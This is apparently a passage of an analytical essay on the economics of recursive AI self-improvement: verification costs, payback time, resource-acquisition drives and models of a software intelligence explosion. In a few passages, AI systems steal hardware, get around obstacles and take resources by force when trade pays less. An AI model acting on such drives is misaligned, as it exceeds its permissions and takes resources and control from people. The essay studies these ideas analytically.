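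Competition can also reduce the number of changes a system attempts. Turchin thinks testing is the slowest part of self-improvement, because a more complex system has many more ways to fail. He argues that if a system's rival spends no time improving itself, the system may choose only a few small changes, which take less time and have more predictable results.

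## Whether savings can replace new resources

If a system's resources are fixed, any computation it uses to check a successor is taken from its ordinary work. It can recover that loss only if the successor does the same work with less computation. Whether the system can keep improving depends on how long each successor takes to make up the loss, and on how that time changes from one improvement to the next.

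### The account for one change

Let $D$, $V$ and $I$ be the work of designing, verifying and installing a successor, and let $S$ be the work it saves in each period. *Payback time* is how long the successor must run before its savings equal those costs:

$$\text{payback time}=\frac{D+V+I}{S}$$

The work of verification includes checking candidates that the system rejects. If each check takes 300 units of work and one candidate in four passes, the system does an average of 1,200 units of checking for each successor it adopts. A successor that saves 100 units per period then takes 12 periods to save as much work as the checking used, compared with three if every candidate passed.

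In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro treats efficiency as one of the "drives" that almost any goal would give a rational system. He writes that discovering and implementing an efficiency improvement takes resources only once, while the benefits last for the system's lifetime. He concludes that systems will work rapidly to become more efficient, because earlier improvements bring benefits for longer.

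That list of costs should include verification, which Omohundro clearly thinks matters. In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that systems will deliberate quite carefully before modifying themselves, since a change that subtly altered their goals could spoil their whole future. He also said that a more efficient algorithm gives better performance "forever", but a later redesign can end the benefit. Suppose a change uses 300 units of resources and saves 100 per period. If the system moves after two periods to a new design that would have been just as good without the change, it has recovered only 200 of the 300 units.

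The system must also have a use for what it saves. Under Omohundro's *resource balance principle*, a system should shift resources between its parts until each part would benefit equally from a little more. A system short of memory gains little from a routine that saves processor time, unless it can use the extra time to get by with less memory.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist sceptical about how far self-improvement can go, argues informally in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be as capable as the new one. This suggests that there can be no savings at all, but it ignores time. Suppose an incumbent sorts lists of a million records with the crude routine, which needs 500 billion comparisons per list, and that finding and proving the merging routine takes as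 much work as a trillion comparisons. The incumbent could always have sorted a list by first inventing the better method, but for a single list that would have been slower. By the third list, inventing and using the new routine has taken less work in total than the crude routine would have.

### Repeated rounds

Suppose a system does 1,000 units of work per period, and each successor does 10 percent more than the last on the same hardware. The first check takes 300 units of work, and design and installation take none. The table compares checks whose work grows by 10 percent each round with checks whose work doubles each round.

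| Round | Gain per period | Check, growing 10% | Payback, in periods | Check, doubling | Payback, in periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| 2 | 110 | 330 | 3 | 600 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 121 | 363 | 3 | 1,200 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 133 | 399 | 3 | 2,400 | 18.0 |
| 5 | 146 | 439 | 3 | 4,800 | 32.8 |

In general, if the system starts with $W$ units of work per period, gains a fraction $g$ each round, pays $V$ for the first check and multiplies the cost of checking by $c$ each round, the payback time in round $n$ is

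$$\frac{V}{gW}\left(\frac{c}{1+g}\right)^{n-1}$$

Checks can take more work every round without making the rounds longer, as long as $c$ is no larger than $1+g$. If the work per check and the system's output both grow by 10 percent per round, a system that puts all its work into self-improvement finishes a round every 0.3 periods, and its output grows exponentially, by about 37 percent per period, with no new hardware. If checks stayed at 300 units, the rounds would get shorter and shorter, and the formula would give infinite output after 3.3 periods. No real system could do that, so either the gains would shrink or some other delay would limit the pace.

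If the resources needed for checking double each round, the fifth check uses everything the system can produce in 3.3 periods. The system may still benefit from improving itself. Suppose it has 40 periods left to run and does no ordinary work until its improvements are finished. It would do 40,000 units of ordinary work with no improvement, about 53,230 with four rounds, about 53,280 with five, and only 48,050 with six. So it should stop after the fifth round, which lets it do a third more work than it would with no improvement.

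This is a problem for the 2010 argument's claim that the gains from self-modification cannot cover the resources needed for verification. Here they cover verification for five rounds but not the sixth, even though the resources needed grow far faster than the gains. The argument better supports a prediction that improvement will stop than a claim that it can't begin.

### When the gains shrink

Payback time also gets longer if each check uses the same resources but the gains shrink. Suppose every check uses 300 units, and the gains start at 10 percent and halve each round. Payback then takes 3, 5.5, 10.4, 20.3 and 40.0 periods in the first five rounds. A system with 40 periods left should now stop after the fourth round. Stopping there would lose little, because even unlimited further rounds could not raise the total improvement above about 21 percent.

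Yampolskiy's example of this pattern is an optimizing compiler that compiles itself. The first round might make it 20 percent more efficient and the second 3 percent, and after a few more rounds there might be no gain. These figures are illustrative. With checks of 300 units and the same 1,000 units of work, the first round would make up for its check in 1.5 periods and the second in 8.3, while a round with no gain never would.

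The economist Robin Hanson made a similar claim about tools that people use to improve other tools. In a 2008 essay, which opens a book of his debates with Yudkowsky, he wrote that a set of tools can sometimes improve one another especially quickly, but that such "storms of mutual improvement" usually run out soon.

The history of AI gives this view some support. In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007), an AI and nanotechnology researcher, describes how one learning program after another stopped at a disappointingly low level. He reports that many researchers had come to call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". The usual examples were Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which searched for interesting new concepts and seemed to work well at first.

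Hall thought the label was a mistake. He pointed out that evolution faces the same difficulty, because each new structure enlarges the space of possible next ones. By that reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, he inferred that some technique keeps reducing the search as complexity grows, and that programmers might be able to copy it. In the account's terms, such a technique would keep $D$ down. Checking can also take less work, as when a Gödel machine reuses a successful proof technique. So shrinking gains are common when the method of improvement stays the same, but it's less clear what happens when the method improves.

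### What better software cannot save

Some tasks require a minimum amount of work. Any program that checks whether a name is on an unsorted list must, in the worst case, look at every entry, and the merging routine is already within a tenth of the minimum for sorting. Other tasks have a best possible answer. Yampolskiy mentions checkers, which researchers have solved, so a program that already plays it perfectly can become faster but can't play any better.

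He goes further and argues that, if standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and better approximations will come from more hardware rather than more intelligence. The claim about hardware doesn't follow, because a problem can be too hard to solve exactly and still leave a lot of room for better software. For example, if a salesman has to visit many cities, always going to the nearest unvisited one typically gives a route about 25 percent longer than the shortest. A method from the 1970s gets within about 2 percent with only modest extra computation.

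Physics also sets limits, but they are mostly irrelevant to a system with fixed hardware. At room temperature, erasing a bit of information must release about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules of heat, and today's chips release far more. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, expects the drive to efficiency to lead eventually to reversible computing, which avoids most erasures and could use even less energy. But these savings require new machines. Software on an existing processor can only make better use of the operations it already performs. If a program keeps the processor busy 40 percent of the time, perfect scheduling could make the program 2.5 times as fast, and any further gain would have to come from doing fewer operations.

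A third limit is information. Yampolskiy describes Matt Mahoney's result that if each version of a program produces the next without outside input, the $n$th version contains at most about $\log n$ more bits of information than the first. This is because anyone could reconstruct the millionth version from the first version and the number 1,000,000, which takes only 20 bits to write down. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

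Whether savings can replace new resources depends on what counts as knowledge. A table of the first billion prime numbers adds almost no information in Mahoney's sense, because a short program can generate it, but it can save a great deal of time. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became stronger at Go than any person by playing against itself, given only the rules. Mahoney's result is much more restrictive for facts that don't follow from what the system already has, such as where a mineral deposit is or how a patient will respond to a drug.

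A system can get such facts only by observing. Schmidhuber expected that a Gödel machine might rewrite its solver to run experiments on its environment. A faster program can analyze the results of an experiment in less time, but it can't shorten the experiment itself, such as a year-long drug trial.

### A measured case: AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported savings from AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. One saving came from the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, which no job can then use. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for placing jobs that wastes less of this capacity. DeepMind tested the formula in a simulator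 that replayed past workloads, then installed it across the company. By the announcement, the formula had been running for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate, and that a search uses thousands of samples from the language models. It gave no total for the scheduling search. Suppose the search tested 5,000 candidates at 100 processor-hours each, or 500,000 processor-hours altogether. In a fleet of a million processors, a saving of 0.7 percent frees 7,000 processor-hours every hour, so the fleet would recover the computing used by the search in about three days. With the same percentage saving, an owner of 1,000 processors would need about eight years to recover it.

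AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the code that trains Gemini by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the code accounted for only about 5 percent of training time, so even reducing its running time to zero would have shortened training by only about 5 percent. Savings from software are generally limited in this way. Once a system has improved one part, the other parts take up a larger share of the total, and the system has to find the next gain among them.

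AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so by speeding up Gemini's training it improves, in a small way, the process that produces its successor. DeepMind called these gains moderate and said the feedback loop takes months. People chose the targets and built the tests. The case shows that automated search can free computing capacity at a large scale, but it doesn't show several rounds in which the savings from one supply the computing for the next.

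Later work suggests that the search itself can use far fewer resources. In September 2025 the company Sakana AI reported that its similar system, ShinkaEvolve, had found a record solution to a problem about packing circles into a square after trying only 150 programs. But a computer can score a packing almost instantly, so this reduces the work of design more than the work of verification.

### Saving, acquiring or trading

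Omohundro lists resource acquisition as a separate drive from efficiency, not an alternative to it, and gives it much the same justification. Most goals need computation, matter and energy, and the sooner a system has them, the longer it can use them. A system that follows both drives compares the two at each step. Suppose that 300 units of work could obtain hardware that adds 150 units per period. The system would recover that work in two periods, compared with three for the first rewrite in the example above and 33 for the fifth rewrite in the version where checks double. If the work needed to obtain hardware stays the same, acquisition becomes more attractive as checking takes more work.

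Extra copies of a familiar machine also need very little verification, because they run the program the system already trusts. Yampolskiy doesn't count buying more machines as recursive self-improvement, since the system gets no better at improving itself. That definition is fair, but it gives a system no reason to prefer rewriting itself over buying more machines.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* asks the same question in terms of *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much further improvement a system gets when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself again. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to $k=1.0006$ new ones. He describes three cases:

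- With $k$ below 1, improvement fizzles out. If an amount of work $w$ returns only $\log w$, then 1,000 units return about 6.91, and reinvesting those as well raises the return only to 6.915.
- With $k$ slightly above 1, AI adds to steady exponential growth like that of the world economy, and no single system contributes more than a tiny part of it.
- With $k$ well above 1 and quick returns, there is an intelligence explosion.

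The speed of the returns also matters, as the reactor shows. Its neutrons doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that appeared late. With the same $k$ and no late neutrons, they would have doubled every tenth of a second. Self-improvement similarly slows when each round takes a long time to recover the resources it used, even if every round is worthwhile. The philosopher David Chalmers said the key issue is whether an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design, but that condition concerns only the gains. In the example where checks double, improvement has to stop even though the gains stay at 10 percent throughout.

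In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, the AI makes its first quick gains by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing time on far more hardware. He assumes that these easy gains run out, and that by then the AI is clever enough to build new technology. So in his scenario, savings don't have to replace new resources for long. He also expects a rational system to look for a way around any obstacle its preferences allow it to avoid, which would include a shortage of hardware.

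In *Engineering Utopia* (2008), Hall argued that an AI at roughly human level would do better to specialize in what it does best and buy its improvements from others, because a whole economy makes better hardware and software than one newcomer can. In his 2007 paper, he had also expected unlimited self-improvement to need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, because one mind can get stuck in its own way of seeing things, while a community can try many approaches. He concluded that any takeoff would be slower than people had imagined.

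Trade can greatly reduce the resources each system needs for verification, since a seller needs to verify an improvement only once. If 100 buyers share a check that uses 300 units, each buyer's share is three units, which a gain of 100 units per period recovers almost at once. Each buyer must then either trust the seller or receive a proof it can check for itself. The improvement also has to suit all the buyers, which is more likely for a sorting routine than for the part of a system that ranks plans. A system that buys software is also no longer working with fixed resources, even if its hardware stays the same.

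### When a system would seek resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned Omohundro's claim about resource acquisition into a set of theorems. Its model divides the world into separate regions. An agent allocates resources to each region and chooses an action there, which may consume or produce resources. The agent picks the plan that leads to the final state it values most.

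They define a *cheap lunch* as a series of actions in one region that produces new resources and returns whatever it borrowed. Suppose the agent doesn't care about a region in itself, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle. Then at least one best plan takes resources from that region. If the new resources also let the agent reach a better outcome than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region. The result still holds if the agent cares about the region a little, provided the improvement elsewhere outweighs the most the agent could lose there.

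Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region with ten 0s and is indifferent to another with ten bits. If it uses only the first region, it has to burn five bits to change the other five, and ends with five 1s. If it burns the whole second region instead, it ends with ten. A cleverer program couldn't get more 1s from the first region alone, because each change takes one unit of energy.

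Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a cheap lunch as an action that eventually returns the resources it uses, such as making solar panels, which takes energy at first and returns more later. Their formal definition is stricter, since it requires the agent to have its resources back at the end of every time step. A panel that takes three years to return its energy qualifies only if a step lasts at least three years. The theorems therefore leave out how long the return takes, which a system most needs to know when choosing between a rewrite and a purchase.

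The agent also uses no resources to find its best plan, and it is not part of the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge both limitations, and say that the second makes it awkward to model an agent that improves its own intelligence. They therefore show when extra resources are worth taking, but not when those resources are worth more than better software.

Their model does bear on Hall's other claim for trade, that powerful AIs would behave ethically to benefit from it. An agent in the model trades only as long as trading gets it more than taking resources by force. They therefore think it is reasonable to expect cooperation from a machine only if it isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

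### Hardware can shorten payback

The Gödel machine can combine the two approaches. Schmidhuber imagines one that will run for 100 years and has a hard problem to solve. It might prove that its expected reward will increase if it spends 10 years building faster hardware from materials in its environment. If it gets nothing else done in that time, the new hardware has to be at least 11 percent faster to make up for the lost years in the remaining 90. If the hardware is twice as fast, the machine does as much work in those 90 years as it would have done in 180 at its old speed. The proof would need axioms that rule out some misfortunes, such as somebody taking the materials away.

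More hardware lets a software improvement make up sooner for the work spent checking it. A rewrite that raises output by 10 percent gains 100 units of work per period on a system that does 1,000, and 200 on the same system with twice the hardware. If the check still takes 300 units, the gain makes up for it in 1.5 periods instead of 3. Better software also makes each additional machine 10 percent more productive. Hardware and software improvements would be substitutes only if the system had a fixed amount of work to do and no use for spare capacity.

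This advantage depends on how the work needed for a check changes as the hardware grows. Proving that a sorting routine is correct takes the same work however many machines will run it. But if a system uses its new hardware to train a larger model, and can judge the design only by training it at full size, the work of checking grows with the hardware, and recouping that work takes no less time.

In the example where checks double each round, the savings alone can't keep payback at three periods. The system would also have to add about 82 percent more hardware every round. Its growth would then depend mainly on outside resources, as Kruel argued, and each round of better software would slightly reduce how much it had to acquire.

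## What models of AI research say about fixed resources

The earlier examples assumed how fast checks grow and gains shrink. Several economists have tried to estimate similar rates for AI development. They ask whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate, and keep accelerating, with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. This is usually called a *software intelligence explosion*.

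### Experiments as checks

Proof is of little use for showing that a trained network has become more capable, so AI developers check new designs mainly by experiment. To test a new training rule, for example, a researcher trains one model with it and one without it, then compares them. *Experiment compute* is the computation used for such trials. It excludes the final training run, which produces the model a company releases, and the computation used to serve users. It only roughly measures the computation used for verification, because some of it goes into exploring ideas rather than confirming that a design is better.

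Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI development, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. By its estimate, about 10 percent of this, or around $500 million, went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments. Epoch AI based the split on reports of OpenAI's total computing expenses and its own estimates of what it cost to train the models OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025.

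OpenAI's spending has grown a lot since then. According to Epoch AI, its projected budget for research computing in 2025 was about $9 billion, and it has committed about $50 billion to all computing in 2026. But there is no equally detailed breakdown for those years.

The newest evidence on the split between experiments and final training runs comes from two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research computing when they prepared to go public. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, from March 2026, finds that final runs were again the smaller part at both. Companies that follow the leaders might need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and Epoch AI considers three companies too few to settle the matter.

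These budgets show that developers think experiments are worth paying for, but not what would happen if a company had a million AI researchers and no more compute for experiments than before.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

That depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between computing and labour, which economists write as $\sigma$. It measures how easily one input can take the place of the other. A common formula for research effort $F$ is

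$$F(K,L)=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $K$ is experiment compute, $L$ is labour, whether human or AI, and $\gamma$ is the weight on computing. Suppose both weights are one half and both inputs start at 1. The table shows research effort when labour grows and experiment compute doesn't.

| Labour multiplied by | $\sigma=0$ | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=2.58$ |
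|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 100 | 3,200 |

When $\sigma$ is below 1, the inputs are *complements*, and a fixed supply of experiments limits research effort however much labour there is. When it is above 1, they are *substitutes*, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. Either seems possible. More researchers could choose experiments more carefully and get more out of small ones, but somebody eventually has to test an idea by running it.

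Whitfill and Wu tried to measure $\sigma$ with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company got its research done as cheaply as it could, so that it used more of whichever input became cheaper. This gives the equation

$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+\text{constant}$$

where $H$ is the number of human researchers, $w$ is their wage and $r$ is the price of computing. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The baseline estimate of $\sigma$ is 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to computing prices, a company uses about six times as much computing per researcher. On that estimate, the two are strong substitutes.

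The baseline treats a unit of computing as equally useful whatever the size of the newest models. A second version instead measures computing by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest model. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. In this version, the estimate of $\sigma$ falls to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, frontier experiments and labour are perfect complements, and even ten thousand times as many researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

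The main weakness is the data on research computing. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if it did. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent nine times as much on experiments as on final runs that year, so the two sources must draw the line between research and training in very different places.

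The baseline estimate is not very robust either. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating computing prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though its margin of error includes 1. A value just below 1 might not matter soon, because with the equal weights in the table, research effort could still grow more than 300-fold before reaching the ceiling.

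It's also hard to choose between the two versions. If raw computing were the right measure, accounting for model size shouldn't have changed the estimate, but it changed the estimate completely. However, the baseline has better data. The choice probably depends on how far experiments can shrink without misleading the researcher, as with the small models discussed earlier. Both versions also describe years when people did nearly all the research, so they may be a poor guide to a company whose researchers are mostly AI.

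### The case for acceleration on fixed hardware

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organization Forethought, and several co-authors have made the best-known case that software alone could be enough. Toby Ord sets out the core of their model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software and $\dot A$ the speed at which it improves. Then

$$\dot A=\delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

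where $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI can do all the research, the amount of labour is the number of chips $C$ times the efficiency of the software, so $L=CA$. Substituting gives

$$\dot A=\delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

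With $C$ fixed, progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. Economists call the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ the *returns to software research*. At a ratio of 1.2, each doubling of cumulative research takes about 13 percent less time than the one before, and at 0.8 it takes about 15 percent longer.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of the returns. Daniel Eth and Davidson put them between 1 and 4, while Davidson and Thomas Houlden put them at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Other researchers got 0.83 from computer chess and 1.89 from language models. Most of the central estimates are above 1, so this is a serious argument. Ord adds that the model may understate what could happen, because it lets AI researchers become more efficient to run but not smarter.

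But these equations leave out experiments, which in effect assumes that $\sigma$ is above 1. In that case, Whitfill and Wu derive the same condition. If $\sigma$ is below 1, they show that growth can be explosive only if past progress makes ideas so much easier to find that a fixed team of people could have set it off without AI, which they consider fairly implausible. So someone can accept Davidson's returns and still reject his conclusion if they think labour can't replace experiments.

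### What one point of capability has to buy

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is the METR researcher Tom Cunningham, uses *elasticities* to avoid choosing a formula for research effort. The elasticity of one quantity to another is the percentage change in the first when the second rises by 1 percent.

Here $A$ is the efficiency of training, so doubling $A$ halves the computation needed to reach a given ability. Progress accelerates if the growth rate $\dot A/A$ rises as $A$ rises, which happens when 1 percent more $A$ raises $\dot A$ by more than 1 percent. There are two ways it can do so. Past progress affects later progress directly, with elasticity $a$, which has historically been below 1. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which does more research:

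- 1 percent more efficiency raises capability by $c$ percent.
- 1 percent more capability raises research effort by $u$ percent.
- 1 percent more research effort raises $\dot A$ by $e$ percent.

The strength of this loop is the product of the three, so progress accelerates when

$$a+e\,u\,c>1,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{e}{1-a}\times u\times c>1$$

The second form is useful because one can estimate its first factor without knowing $e$ or $a$. If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, that factor equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the factor 1.

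For capability, it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past models suggest that a one-point gain takes about 17 percent more training computation, or algorithms that are better by the same amount. Ideas also get harder to find. With the first factor at 1, keeping up the same pace after a 17 percent improvement takes about 17 percent more research effort. So each point of capability has to supply roughly that much extra effort if the loop is to sustain itself. (The paper gives the threshold as 15 percent, because $1/6.5\approx0.15$ on the logarithmic scale it uses.)

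The estimate of how much each point actually raises productivity is much rougher. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

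According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points is only 4 percent per point. People also tend to report the speed-up on their own tasks, but research effort includes experiments that take as long as before.

But the threshold is about as uncertain as the estimate. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is one estimate in the paper, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent and the 9 percent estimate would exceed it. If efficiency grows by only 50 percent a year, which is an estimate for small models, the threshold is above 40 percent. In a note for METR, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The paper also predicts that the gain per point will rise as AI gets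 better at research, so a shortfall today is weak evidence of a shortfall next year.

In the paper's model, an acceleration might be brief, and one reason is that verifying results takes resources. The paper predicts that AI will help most where results are easy to verify, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, where testing an idea takes a lot of resources. Once the easily checked steps are fast, the other steps limit further gains, as happened when AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training. The paper calls these brief accelerations growth spurts.

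### Two kinds of progress

Davidson's model treats AI labour as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. He shows that both must improve fast enough and neither can make up for the other.

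If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do limit how fast research can go. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and every task is essential. With unlimited computing power, people could concentrate on the remaining tenth, and research would go at most ten times as fast as before. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but a fixed number of chips has to cover them all, so each task gets less computing power.

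Tadepalli's two conditions are

$$r_E=\frac{g_\nu}{g_R}>1\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C=\frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}>1$$

The first compares the growth rate of efficiency, $g_\nu$, with that of research inputs, $g_R$. The second requires the growth rate of capability, which nobody has measured directly because there is no full list of research tasks. Tadepalli calculates it from $g_h$, the growth rate of METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. The share of horizon growth that comes from better software is $s$, and $k$ depends on how research work divides between short and long tasks. On his estimate of $k$, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The parameter $\sigma$ measures how far research tasks can replace one another.

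With Tadepalli's central figures, efficiency returns are $0.92/0.86=1.07$, which only just meets the condition for efficiency, and capability returns are 3.45. The 95 percent ranges are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them, only efficiency fell short in 37 percent, only capability fell short in 7 percent, and both fell short in 7 percent.

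He says that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only show how widely the evidence varies. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. The four estimates of this rate that he combines include one of about 9 percent a year and another of more than threefold a year.

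In this model, "compute" means only the computing that runs AI researchers. The model leaves out experiment compute and sets no limit on the computing needed to train a successor. This omission, its largest, matters a great deal for the resources that checking would require. Tadepalli names experiments as one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. So the 49 percent describes what AI labour could do if experiments and training were never in short supply. If experiments complement labour, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, a fixed supply of them could stop the acceleration even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold. The model also leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which could make an explosion more likely.

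A related problem is that Tadepalli counts AI as able to do every task up to the time horizon, although it fails half its attempts at tasks of that length. He points out that the horizon for 80 percent success has grown just as fast, so the choice of cutoff doesn't affect his growth rate. That is a good answer about growth, but the model still leaves out the time spent checking which attempts succeeded.

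### How long each round takes

All these models treat progress as continuous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats it as a series of rounds, in which each AI system has to finish its successor before the successor can start on the next one. Let $T_n$ be the length of round $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ the improvement it brings. Ord proves that $A$ becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if

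$$\sum T_n \text{ is finite}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$$

Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for missing the other. If rounds shorten like $1/n$, there is no such explosion even if each round multiplies $A$ by $2^A$, because the total time still grows without limit. If they shorten like $1/n^{1.01}$, adding just $1/n$ to $A$ in each round is enough to cause one. Nobody expects a real system to become infinitely capable, but in the theorem the length of the round drives the most extreme growth.

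Suppose designing and training the first successor takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without verification, infinitely many rounds would fit into 24 months. The table shows how much a check of fixed length in every round would slow this down, assuming each round doubles capability.

| Length of each check | Rounds finished in three years | Eventual growth per year |
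|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 4,096-fold |
| 3 months | 4 | 16-fold |
| 12 months | 1 | 2-fold |

After the first few rounds, checking takes nearly all the time, so speeding up design further would hardly help. A system could start designing the next successor while the check runs, but the older version would then do the design work, and it might have to start over if the candidate failed.

Ord thinks a round of self-improvement probably has some minimum length. A better scaffold, the program around a language model, can take seconds to design, but better training methods take months, and a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. He expects growth to speed up as AI takes over the work, then settle at a fast exponential rate before it levels off. Training is one part of a round, and Epoch AI found that the time leading language models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold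 a year since 2020, although it also calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense.

Progress can still be fast with a minimum round length. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate. But the minimum does affect how to read the calibrations above, because a fixed delay turns an infinite explosion in Tadepalli's equations into very fast but finite growth. Ord also shows that returns measured over a limited range can't confirm or rule out an explosion, since the outcome depends on how returns behave at all higher levels.

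### What the laboratories report

The companies' own figures give some indication of which parts of research are still held up by checking. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't see whether designing experiments or judging their results is less automated than other work. It used its own models for the ratings, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

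OpenAI's figures are also hard to interpret. In July 2026 the company said that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. On fixed hardware, running more agents would leave fewer chips for experiments. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. This suggests that people were still following the work closely, but it doesn't directly measure checking, because stepping in may mean correcting a plan or supplying a missing file.

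*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites company figures showing that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while staff estimated that their productivity had risen about fourfold. Time spent reviewing and testing might explain part of the difference, though AI may also write longer programs. In company tests, models usually beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, where a score shows at once whether a change helped. The same models did poorly on complicated debugging.

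A system that chooses better experiments should need fewer of them. Anthropic compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. Anthropic hasn't reported how much computing those choices saved.
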